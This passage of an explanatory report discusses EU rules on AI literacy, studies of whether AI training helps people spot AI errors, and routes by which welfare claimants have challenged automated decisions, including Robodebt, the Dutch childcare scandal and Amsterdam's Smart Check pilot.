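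In Spain, workers can get free AI courses, training subsidised by the public employment service, and grants from Google and Fundae, a foundation for workplace training. *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea*, an article on the Spanish news site *Talent24H*, lists these as ways for companies to strengthen their staff's skills. A claimant who took one of these courses could benefit, but the courses are meant to improve skills for work rather than to help people challenge a public agency.

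### Article 4 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also gives organisations that supply or use AI a duty to teach AI literacy. From 2 February 2025, the original Article 4, quoted in the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, required them to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operated or used AI systems on their behalf.

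The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that article on 27 July 2026. Under the new text, organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual.

This weakens the duty less than it may seem, because the old wording already required only an organisation's best efforts, not that every employee reach a set standard. The main loss is the word "sufficient", which gave critics some basis for arguing that a course had taught too little. Under the new wording, an agency can more easily defend a short course by showing that it was a real attempt to help staff learn.

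According to the regulation, a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and created extra work, especially for smaller firms. The Commission had first proposed removing the duty from organisations and giving responsibility to itself and the member states, according to Mondaq. Parliament and the member states' governments kept the duty on organisations in a weaker form. They also required the Commission and member states to support organisations' efforts, and the Commission to publish practical examples.

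The duty covers organisations of any size and extends to contractors who operate AI for them. Talent24H reports the Commission's example of employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text. Their employer should warn them about made-up answers. National authorities have supervised the duty since August 2026, and penalties depend on national law. The Bundesnetzagentur says organisations don't need a certificate or a standard course, but recommends keeping records of their training. It warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed.

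Organisations don't have to teach the general public about AI. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from its definition of "deployer", so a claimant who uses a chatbot at home has no duty to train herself.

Article 4 covers claimants indirectly, because an organisation planning its training must consider the people on whom it will use the system. An agency should therefore teach caseworkers how a wrong flag affects a family with no savings. It could invite claimants to help write that part of the course, though Article 4 doesn't require this.

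## Whether understanding AI helps people catch its errors

An AI course may lead a caseworker to question more fraud flags, but that is an improvement only if she gets better at telling wrong flags from correct ones.

Few experiments on teaching AI literacy have counted both the errors people catch and the correct outputs they reject. The two described most fully here were small. In one, a short text about ChatGPT made students reject more of its correct answers without clearly helping them catch its mistakes. In the other, which wasn't randomised, pupils who attended a workshop questioned a chatbot more, and there are some signs that they also became better at choosing what to question.

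### Objecting more and objecting better

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on ways of presenting AI advice, shows how a simple count of objections can mislead. Participants had some ability to spot errors, since they overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. Overall, they overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides were mistakes because the advice was right in 75% of trials.

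Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") compares the two rejection rates:

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. In a spreadsheet, NORM.S.INV does this conversion. The table applies the formula to three invented caseworkers.

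| Caseworker | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 16% | 1 |
| Ben | 84% | 50% | 1 |
| Carla | 84% | 84% | 0 |

Anna and Ben are equally good at telling wrong flags from correct ones, but Ben objects more readily. Carla catches as many wrong flags as Ben, but only because she rejects nearly everything.

The formula is based on a simple model of judgement, in which each flag gives a caseworker a stronger or weaker impression that it is wrong, and she rejects it if that impression exceeds her threshold. Wrong flags give a stronger impression on average than correct ones, but the two distributions overlap. The measure d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. A course that teaches her what a wrong flag looks like increases d′, whereas one that only makes her more suspicious lowers her threshold, so she rejects wrong and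 correct flags more often and d′ stays the same.

A higher d′ is better, but the agency can't use it to decide where the threshold should be. That depends on what happens when a reviewer questions a flag. If the reviewer makes a two-minute phone call, Ben's readiness to question flags may serve claimants better than Anna's habits, but if the reviewer closes the file, Ben will let many real cases of fraud go.

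The measure also needs outputs that someone can mark as right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a chatbot's answers can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. An evaluator can partly address this by splitting a long answer into separate claims. Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish over-reliance, a behavior, from trust, a feeling. An evaluator should therefore record whether people accept each output, not just whether they say they trust the system.

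### A four-minute text about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested an AI literacy text on Estonian students in their last year of school, randomly assigning them to an intervention group or a control group. Both groups read a brief introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The intervention group also read about how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write a good prompt and what mistakes ChatGPT makes, with screenshots of real errors. On average, the intervention group spent 4.3 minutes reading and the control group spent 0.9 minutes.

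All the students then tried eight maths puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of a real ChatGPT answer, and half of these answers were wrong. Students decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer and, if they declined, chose from four others.

The table shows the results for the 36 students in the analysis. The d′ values were calculated from the group averages and don't come from the paper.

| Group | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Gap | d′ |
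|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (17 students) | 44.1% | 19.1% | 25.0 points | 0.73 |
| AI literacy text (19 students) | 51.3% | 36.8% | 14.5 points | 0.37 |

Students who read the full text rejected about seven percentage points more of the wrong answers, which was not a significant difference, and nearly 18 points more of the correct answers, which was significant. If the text had made them more suspicious without changing how well they could tell correct answers from wrong ones, then given how many more correct answers they rejected, they should have rejected about 65% of the wrong ones. They rejected only 51%, so d′, which measures that ability, fell by half.

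This doesn't prove that the text made students worse at spotting errors. Each student judged only four wrong answers and four correct ones. If a student's two rejection rates are unrelated, the 95% interval for the change in the gap between them runs from about 36 points narrower to 15 points wider. A study using the same puzzles would need more than 200 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point change.

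Two details of the analysis add to the uncertainty. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who read the intervention text in under 30 seconds but had no such rule for the control text, which may have made the intervention group more attentive than the control group. Their p-value for wrong answers, 0.236, also appears to come from a one-sided test, although they seem to have used a two-sided test for correct answers. A two-sided test for wrong answers would give about 0.47, and neither value is significant.

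When a system is usually right, a small increase in suspicion can lead people to reject many correct answers for each extra error they catch. Suppose a benefits chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and people reject them at the same rates as the Estonian students. The control group would catch 22 errors and reject 182 correct answers, while the group that read the text would catch 26 errors and reject 350 correct answers. In practice, people would probably behave differently with a chatbot that was right 95% of the time. They might well catch fewer errors, because earlier research found that people over-relied more on automation that was always highly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varied.

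### Why the text may not have worked

One explanation is that the text gave students only a general warning. They read that ChatGPT can get even simple maths and logic problems wrong, and every puzzle in the test was a maths or logic problem. This gave them a reason to doubt all eight answers but little help in deciding which four to reject.

The test also didn't let students use much of what the text taught. The text recommended asking ChatGPT the same question several times and telling it to solve problems step by step, but the students had only a screenshot. They could still check the reasoning in the screenshot for mistakes, which takes some skill at maths.

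Students in both groups rejected a total of 69 wrong answers but then chose the correct alternative in only 22 cases (32%). Guessing among four options would give 25%, so some of these rejections may have been little more than hunches. A claimant who only has a feeling that a decision is wrong gives a reviewer very little to check.

Puppart and Aru attribute over-reliance partly to fast thinking, because students who took longer over wrong answers accepted fewer of them. But students who took longer over correct answers also rejected more of them, so telling people to slow down might not make them more accurate.

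Puppart and Aru also doubt that the text made students generally averse to ChatGPT, because aversion should have led them to accept fewer wrong answers too. Students did accept somewhat fewer, but the sample was too small to show whether that drop was real, so aversion remains a plausible explanation.

Other short texts seem to have worked better. According to Puppart and Aru, Chiang and Yin (2021) found that a short text reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI system performs worse on data unlike the data it has seen before. Such a warning gives people a reason to doubt particular outputs. If an agency had evidence that its fraud score was less reliable for people who had recently arrived from abroad, a caseworker could use a similar warning about that. Puppart and Aru report only the effect on over-reliance, so it isn't clear whether people also rejected correct advice more often.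 They also cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), who found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

### Warnings and interface changes

A larger randomised experiment tested on-screen aids instead of teaching. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) recruited 400 people for two kinds of task: logic questions from a law school admission test and estimates of the number of beans in a jar. People answered each question alone, saw advice from a language model, and answered again. Some saw plain advice, while others saw advice with a disclaimer, advice with uncertain words highlighted, or guidance that left them to work out the answer.

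These aids reduced over-reliance, but people also relied less on good advice, so they generally didn't get better at deciding when to rely on the model. The disclaimer did improve people's decisions on the logic questions, but not on the estimates. In some conditions, people's confidence also rose more after they had wrongly accepted or rejected advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a similar pattern. Participants rejected 43.8% of wrong advice and 32.2% of correct advice with one interface, and 35.4% and 22.6% with another. They were about equally good at telling wrong advice from correct advice with either interface (d′ is about 0.31 for the first and 0.38 for the second), although counting only the errors caught would favor the first.

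Changing how often people object seems much easier than helping them object to the right outputs. An agency that adds a warning to its software should therefore check whether staff are rejecting more correct outputs before it says they have become more vigilant.

### A two-hour workshop in a French school

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils more practice. In a two-hour workshop at a French middle school, pupils aged about 13 to 15 learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. Then, in small groups, they predicted for each exercise whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked another question if necessary.

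Two days later, pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot, using a suggested prompt for each. Only three of the prompts contained all the information the chatbot needed, and the researchers didn't tell pupils this. A control group did the same problems without attending the workshop.

| Group | Poor prompts rejected | Good prompts rejected | Gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (40 pupils) | 33.3% | 20.8% | 12.5 points | 0.38 |
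| Workshop (76 pupils) | 48.5% | 25.6% | 22.9 points | 0.62 |

The d′ values in this table are again calculated from group averages. Clerc and colleagues instead calculated d′ for each pupil and got averages of 0.28 and 0.53, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.15).

Workshop pupils rejected significantly more poor prompts than the control group did, but not significantly more good ones. The workshop's effect on poor prompts wasn't significantly larger than its effect on good prompts (interaction p = 0.23), so the result could reflect better judgement, a greater tendency to reject prompts in general, or both.

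The clearest sign of better judgement is in how pupils rated the chatbot's answers. Both groups distinguished somewhat between answers to good prompts and answers to poor ones, but the workshop group did so significantly more sharply (interaction p = 0.012). This result is closer to error-catching than the prompt results are, because a poor prompt is a fault in the question, not in the chatbot's output. However, the analysis used prompt quality as a proxy for answer quality, and it covered only cases where pupils had accepted the suggested prompt.

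The largest difference was in follow-up questions. After accepting a poor prompt, workshop pupils asked one 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. The main analysis doesn't include the same figures for good prompts, so the workshop may simply have taught pupils to ask more questions in general. That would still be useful, since an unnecessary question to a chatbot takes a few seconds.

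The workshop may also have reduced the harm from rejecting a good prompt. Control pupils scored about four points out of 20 lower when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one. Workshop pupils scored slightly higher when they replaced one, and the difference between the groups was significant. An agency could similarly teach caseworkers to check flags quickly, so that doubting a correct one does little harm.

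Workshop pupils' final answers were only slightly better overall, averaging 11.4 points out of 20 compared with 10.3. Even with a chatbot and two hours of instruction, most pupils scored far below full marks.

The groups may have differed before the workshop, because the school's timetable determined which classes attended. The researchers had no measure of pupils' ability in science. Of the 162 pupils who started, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 didn't finish all six problems. The analysis omits roughly a quarter of the pupils who attended the workshop. If the absent pupils were less interested or less able, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

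### Reading compared with practice

These studies don't establish that practice works and reading doesn't, because they differed in other ways, any of which could explain the results. The French pupils had two hours of teaching, while the Estonian students had about four minutes of reading. The pupils were also younger, could question a live chatbot and did different tasks. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues did compare a text with interactive pages on the same topics, and neither was clearly better.

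There is still a good argument for having people practise judging answers. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. The Estonian text mostly explained the system, while the French workshop also had pupils judge answers and respond to them. To catch a wrong answer about housing benefit, a claimant has to compare it with the rule, and knowing how language models work in general won't give her that rule.

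Practice exercises, like tests, should include both correct and incorrect AI outputs. People then have to find a reason for each decision, and the trainer can tell them which reasons were sound.

### Knowledge that people claim to have

An evaluator can learn little from self-ratings about who will catch errors. Clerc and colleagues asked pupils how familiar they were with ChatGPT, how much they trusted it and how useful they found it. None of these ratings reliably predicted how pupils dealt with prompts and answers, and the correlation between pupils' overall rating and their final score was 0.01. A questionnaire about how well pupils monitored their own thinking was also a poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.04. The ChatGPT questions covered attitudes as well as knowledge and had not been validated for this age group, so a better questionnaire might predict more.

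People who claim to know more about AI may even be slightly worse at judging their own work. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, asked 246 people in the United States to solve 20 logic problems with ChatGPT. Participants averaged 13 correct answers but thought they had gotten 16.5 right. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, and people in an earlier study who worked without AI averaged 9.5. So ChatGPT probably helped, but participants didn't notice how often they and ChatGPT were wrong.

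Participants who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores by more. The correlation was 0.21, so these ratings accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues describe such correlations as small. Participants' ratings of their critical appraisal and practical skill were not significantly correlated with overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues report the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, which rewarded participants for judging their performance accurately.

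This doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. People who think highly of themselves may rate both their knowledge and their test performance generously. Participants also rated their AI literacy after using ChatGPT for 20 problems, which could have affected their ratings.

In a less publicised result that is more relevant to catching errors, participants reported only slightly more confidence in their answers when they were right (82 out of 100) than when they were wrong (77). If one right and one wrong answer were picked from the same participant, the right one would have the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time. People with higher self-rated AI literacy were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

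Marked tests of AI knowledge may be more informative, since scores on Jin and colleagues' test did predict how well students worked with a mostly accurate chatbot. But neither the Estonian nor the French study included one, so it is still unclear whether people who really know more about AI catch more of its errors.

Comparisons based on self-ratings also tend to miss people who know very little. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), half of the 121 participants rated their AI literacy at about 5.3 or higher on a seven-point scale. The lowest of the study's three literacy groups included everyone who rated themselves below 5. Comparing such groups provides little evidence about a claimant who has never heard of a risk score.

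### People who already know more about AI

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They compared the results with participants' "background" in AI, which combines knowledge, familiarity and experience.

People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice even when they should have used it. People with a little background tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know.

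Horowitz and Kahn didn't teach anyone, and people with more background probably differed in other ways, such as education, so background may not have caused this pattern. If it did, a brief course, such as an agency's two-hour session, could move people from knowing nothing to knowing just enough to trust the system too much. In Estonia, however, a short text made students more suspicious. The content of a lesson may therefore matter more than its length, since a lesson about an AI's strengths could encourage trust while one about its failures could discourage it.

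A later study of military cadets raises the same problem of cause and effect. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the AI was better calibrated, which Kahn and colleagues think may reflect their military education and exposure to AI.

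They acknowledge they can't prove this. The academy selects its students, and the cadets were all at an American institution while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also took part in May 2025, about two years or more after the public. ChatGPT had become much more familiar by then, so a new public sample might have done better too.

Agreement with an AI isn't by itself evidence of over-reliance. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than clinicians who were "extremely familiar" with it. We can't tell from this ratio whether the familiar clinicians rejected more bad recommendations, more good ones, or both.

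Knowing the subject, like knowing about AI, can help people catch an AI's errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people from an online panel answered questions about tutoring. When an AI gave them a wrong label, the tutors answered 66% of the questions wrongly and the panel members 75.5%, so expertise offered limited protection. The two groups didn't differ significantly when they had no AI suggestions or when they saw only the AI's reasoning. A benefits agency could test whether an hour learning its rules helps caseworkers catch more errors than an hour learning about AI.

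### How people check AI in everyday life

Many people already know that AI makes mistakes. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people, matched to the US population on age, gender, race, region and income, 70 per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). Several of the researchers work at Google, which makes such systems, and the others work at the Ad Council's research institute.

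Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check AI results at least sometimes, and 13% said they always do. A quarter mentioned comparing results with other sources, such as websites or a search engine. Some said they didn't check because the task was unimportant, they trusted the AI, or checking would defeat the purpose of saving time.

About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it misses mistakes that look plausible. A claimant has less reason to question a chatbot that gives her the right form but the wrong deadline than one that tells her to apply to a ministry that doesn't exist.

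People may also overstate how much they check, since checking sounds responsible. In the Estonian experiment, 34 of the 36 students accepted at least one wrong answer. The students were doing a different task in a different country, so their results don't contradict the survey, but they show why an agency shouldn't use a survey about checking to measure how many errors people catch.

The survey also suggests that knowing about AI's mistakes doesn't necessarily put people off using it. People who said they were very familiar with generative AI had 2.3 times the odds of trusting its results, and 2.6 times the odds of saying it often makes mistakes, compared with people who weren't familiar with it. These figures account for differences in how much people used AI and how they felt about it. People can find a tool useful despite frequent mistakes, especially if they know which ones to look for.

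Trust was much more strongly linked to perceived usefulness than to familiarity. People who considered generative AI very or extremely useful had 21 times the odds of trusting its results, compared with people who saw no use for it. The survey can't show whether familiarity leads to trust or whether people who trust AI use it more and become familiar with it that way. It also can't show whether a course on AI would change people's willingness to use it, because it measured self-rated familiarity and trust.

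Willingness to use AI affects who can find its errors. If sceptical claimants avoid the benefits chatbot and telephone the agency instead, the people most inclined to question its answers will never see them. The fraud score is different because claimants can't opt out of it.

### From a chatbot's error to an institution's system

Overseeing an institution's system differs from catching a chatbot's mistake. Students in the Estonian experiment could see the question, the answer and the reasoning, and could reject the answer on their own. A claimant usually can't see her fraud score and needs someone at the agency to reconsider the decision.

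These experiments are more relevant to caseworkers, who see the system's output and can sometimes overrule it. But caseworkers have targets, managers and other cases waiting. Ibrahim and colleagues note that even skilled professionals can rely on wrong but plausible outputs when they lack the time to evaluate them. A course can't give caseworkers more time, and those who expect trouble for overruling the software may accept a flag they know is wrong.

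None of these studies tested whether AI literacy helps people question real decisions by a public agency. An agency could test this with closed fraud cases where a full investigation later established the facts. It would randomly assign caseworkers to no training, a short text about the score's known weaknesses, or practice on past cases with feedback. Three months later, each caseworker would judge 20 new cases under normal time limits and give a reason for every rejection. The agency would compare d′ between the groups, and a reviewer who didn't know which training each caseworker had received would check the reasons.

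Claimants would need a different test, because they see decisions rather than scores. The agency could give them fictional decision letters, some correct and some containing an error, along with the records behind each one. It would count how many errors people found, how many correct decisions they disputed, and how often they identified which fact was wrong.

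## Getting a system changed after people object to it

A claimant can win back her own payments without changing the system that stopped them. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour who worked there secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She went to court and won, but Dutch policy continued to let investigators search through claimants' lives, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Similarly, if a reviewer corrects one file but the agency leaves its fraud-scoring software unchanged, the next person with similar records will have the same problem.

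### From a first question to a remedy

The table follows a claimant whose payments have stopped.

| Step | What she can ask | How it often fails |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether software played a part | Did a score or automated check affect my case? | The letter doesn't mention it |
| Get reasons | Which facts about me did you use, and where did they come from? | The agency describes the software in general terms |
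| Ask for a review | Who can change this decision, and will you restore my payments meanwhile? | The reviewer relies on the same score |
| Go to an ombudsman or regulator | Are other people affected in the same way? | The office accepts the agency's account |
| Go to court | Does the law allow this method at all? | It costs too much, or a settlement leaves the method in place |
| Join with others | Who else has had this letter? | Nobody has the skills to analyse the cases |
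| Talk to a journalist | Can you get the documents we can't? | The agency attacks the people who complain |

She doesn't have to follow this order. The deadline for a review may keep running while she waits for reasons, so she should ask for the reasons and the review at the same time.

A public register can help with the first step. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes Smart Check, a tool Amsterdam tested for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The entry gives the tool's purpose, lists the impact assessments and provides an email address that an applicant could use to ask whether the city had scored her.

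The European Commission's *AI Act* page explains that people often can't find out why an AI system produced a result, which makes it hard to tell whether it treated someone unfairly. A useful explanation gives the person affected facts they can check and dispute, such as "our records show two adults at your address", rather than a general statement like "our software considers your circumstances".

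The later steps can expose a fault in the whole system. A 2023 investigation by Lighthouse Reports found that Rotterdam's welfare-fraud system was biased against women, parents and people whose first language wasn't Dutch, and the city eventually suspended it. An appeal about one person's score probably wouldn't have revealed this bias.

### Rights in the EU after the 2026 amendment

A claimant in the EU can currently rely more on data protection law than on the AI Act. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she can ask the agency for the personal data it holds about her, which might reveal errors such as an old address or someone else's income. National law can limit this right, for example to protect a fraud investigation.

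Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such a decision, it requires safeguards, which normally include the right to have a person review it. But an agency can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because a caseworker made the decision and used the software's score only as advice. That argument is weak if caseworkers approve nearly every flag without checking it, but the claimant would need figures from the agency to show this.

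Requests for data don't always work either. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) cites earlier research which found that companies generally handle them badly. Groups can get better results than individuals. For example, Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes requests on behalf of drivers and couriers, took part in a case that ended in 2021 with an order for the taxi apps Ola and Uber to share data and reveal details of their automated decisions.

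Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap left by the GDPR. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations, it applies even if a human was involved, and the organisation using the system, not the company that built it, must provide the explanation. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some systems that control access to public benefits. Article 86 doesn't require anyone to change the decision.

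It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The guide, written before the July 2026 amendment, gives a start date of 2 August 2026. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), didn't change Article 86 or postpone it by name, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date stayed the same. But the amendment postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which Annex III systems count as high-risk. An agency could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 doesn't yet apply to any system. It could add that its supplier doesn't yet have to provide the information needed for an explanation, because that duty is also postponed. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them is postponed too.

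A claimant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to. The agency's reading seems stronger, but a court may have to settle the question.

The wait may be longer for older systems. The Act generally applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make such systems comply. An agency that has used the same fraud score for years may therefore claim that it does not have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86 until then.

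Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act has the right to complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The amendment left this article unchanged too. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a ruling on her own case. She can already complain about a breach of rules in force, such as the ban on social scoring. A complaint that the fraud score fails the high-risk requirements would probably be too early.

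Two other changes in the amendment could help people who act for claimants. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the supplier or agency where necessary. Organisations that use AI also gain a legal basis to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This makes it harder for an agency to argue that privacy law prevents it from checking its score for ethnic bias.

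For now, the claimant should ask for a review under national law and for her data under the GDPR. She can also cite Article 86, but she shouldn't miss an appeal deadline while waiting for an answer.

### Four cases compared

The four cases below cover two national benefit schemes, a city pilot and a delivery company.

| | Robodebt, Australia | Dutch childcare benefits | Smart Check, Amsterdam | Shipt, United States |
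|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | People with debt notices, public servants, lawyers and charities | Parents faced false accusations, but the algorithm came to light only in 2019 | A council of benefit recipients and advocates | Workers whose pay fell |
| What they understood | The debts could be wrong and perhaps unlawful | They had not committed the fraud | What the score used and how it could affect people's rights | Pay no longer followed the published formula |
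| What they lacked | An honest account of how the checks had changed | Knowledge of the risk profiles | Results from real use, and a veto | The new formula and other workers' pay |
| Who forced a change | A federal court and a class action | A national scandal brought down the government | The city official in charge | Nobody, as far as the published study shows |
| How long it took | Almost three years after heavy public criticism began | Six years of accusations, with the resignation in 2021 | 20 months after the council's formal objection | About three months to prove the pay cuts, with no reversal reported |

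Robodebt used automated arithmetic rather than machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what she had reported to the welfare agency. Suppose she earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 a fortnight for the whole year, so she appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while claiming. She could explain the mistake using a few payslips, without knowing anything about AI.

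The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The debts averaged about A$4,000 per person. SBS's *'Crude and cruel'* reports that the government wrongly took A$721 million from around 381,000 people, while The New Daily (2023) puts the amount at more than A$750 million.

People objected to the Robodebt scheme, but the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accuses earlier ministers of ignoring victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts for almost five years. The statement comes from those ministers' political opponents, but the summary of the Royal Commission, the official inquiry, also describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The New Daily reports that the inquiry heard evidence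 of officials ignoring advice about whether the scheme was legal.

SBS reported the inquiry's findings that the government attacked critics in the media and falsely maintained that the system hadn't changed. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the final report also severely criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner, which were meant to protect the public. Even a claimant who knew where to complain could therefore have failed to get help.

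In November 2019, the government announced it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful around the same time. In 2020, the government settled a class action, which The New Daily values at A$1.2 billion, and cancelled debts based on averaging. The delay had already done lasting harm. The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* reports that the inquiry identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices.

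The inquiry came later still and delivered its report in July 2023. It heard 115 witnesses over 46 days, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). The inquiry's 57 recommendations included a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, The Standard reports. Such a body could look for patterns without waiting for each person to complain.

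The accused families in the Dutch case had even less information. According to the Pulitzer Center investigation, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The public learned in 2019 that the government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles. Before then, a parent could dispute the facts of her own case, but she could hardly object to a profile she didn't know about. A course on AI might have led her to suspect that a profile existed, but she couldn't have learned from the course what the profile contained.

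The Dutch childcare benefits scandal put families into debt and led the whole government to resign in 2021. The resignation was a form of accountability, but it didn't in itself repay the families.

### What Amsterdam changed and what it refused to change

Smart Check best shows how officials respond to different kinds of objection. Amsterdam wanted it to select fewer welfare applications for investigation while finding more of those with serious errors. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or age.

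In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, which had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. Staff explained the data, the model and the checks for bias, and answered questions, which gave the council much more information than Robodebt's victims had.

The council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. It considered the use of age and other variables discriminatory, and objected to processing so much personal data to catch a small number of cheats. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the team then removed variables that might cause discrimination. The city didn't accept the objection to the whole project and kept developing the model.

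The council made a good argument about proportion that required little technical knowledge. It pointed out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. If a tool screened 1,000 applications, caught 24 of the 30 fraudulent ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the other 970, it would flag 121 people, 97 of them wrongly. More of Smart Check's flags would have been useful than in this example, because it also looked for honest mistakes. But caseworkers' existing investigations found no wrongdoing more than half the time, so the council's concern was reasonable.

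The first bias test came two months after the council's letter. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team changed how much weight it gave to different past cases, and the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared in testing. But when the city then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, the model was more likely to wrongly flag women and people with Dutch nationality.

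The journalists obtained the model and its data through a public records request. They found that applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, a bias the city had not checked for. They report that in the pilot, Smart Check flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding cases worth investigating. Openresearch.amsterdam, however, reports that it appeared better than the old method and reduced false alarms. According to both, the city couldn't rule out discrimination.

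In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended ending the project. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped it later that month. He afterwards told the city council that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very hard to justify, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

Openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation played a crucial role. That is a fair conclusion about the choice of variables, but the evidence is weaker for the decision to stop. The Participation Council had advised the city to stop 20 months earlier, and the city did so only after its own results were disappointing. The earlier objection may still have made those results harder to ignore.

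Stopping Smart Check did not make Amsterdam's process fair. Applications went back to caseworkers, and the city's tests showed that caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. The council was discontinued as of 2024.

### How Shipt workers proved a pay cut

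Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by Target, used to pay workers $5 an order plus 7.5% of the customer's bill. In spring 2020 it began testing a new formula, which it called fairer but didn't publish. Some workers thought their pay had fallen. Each of them could compare their pay for a few orders with what the old formula would have paid, but none of them could tell how widespread the cuts were.

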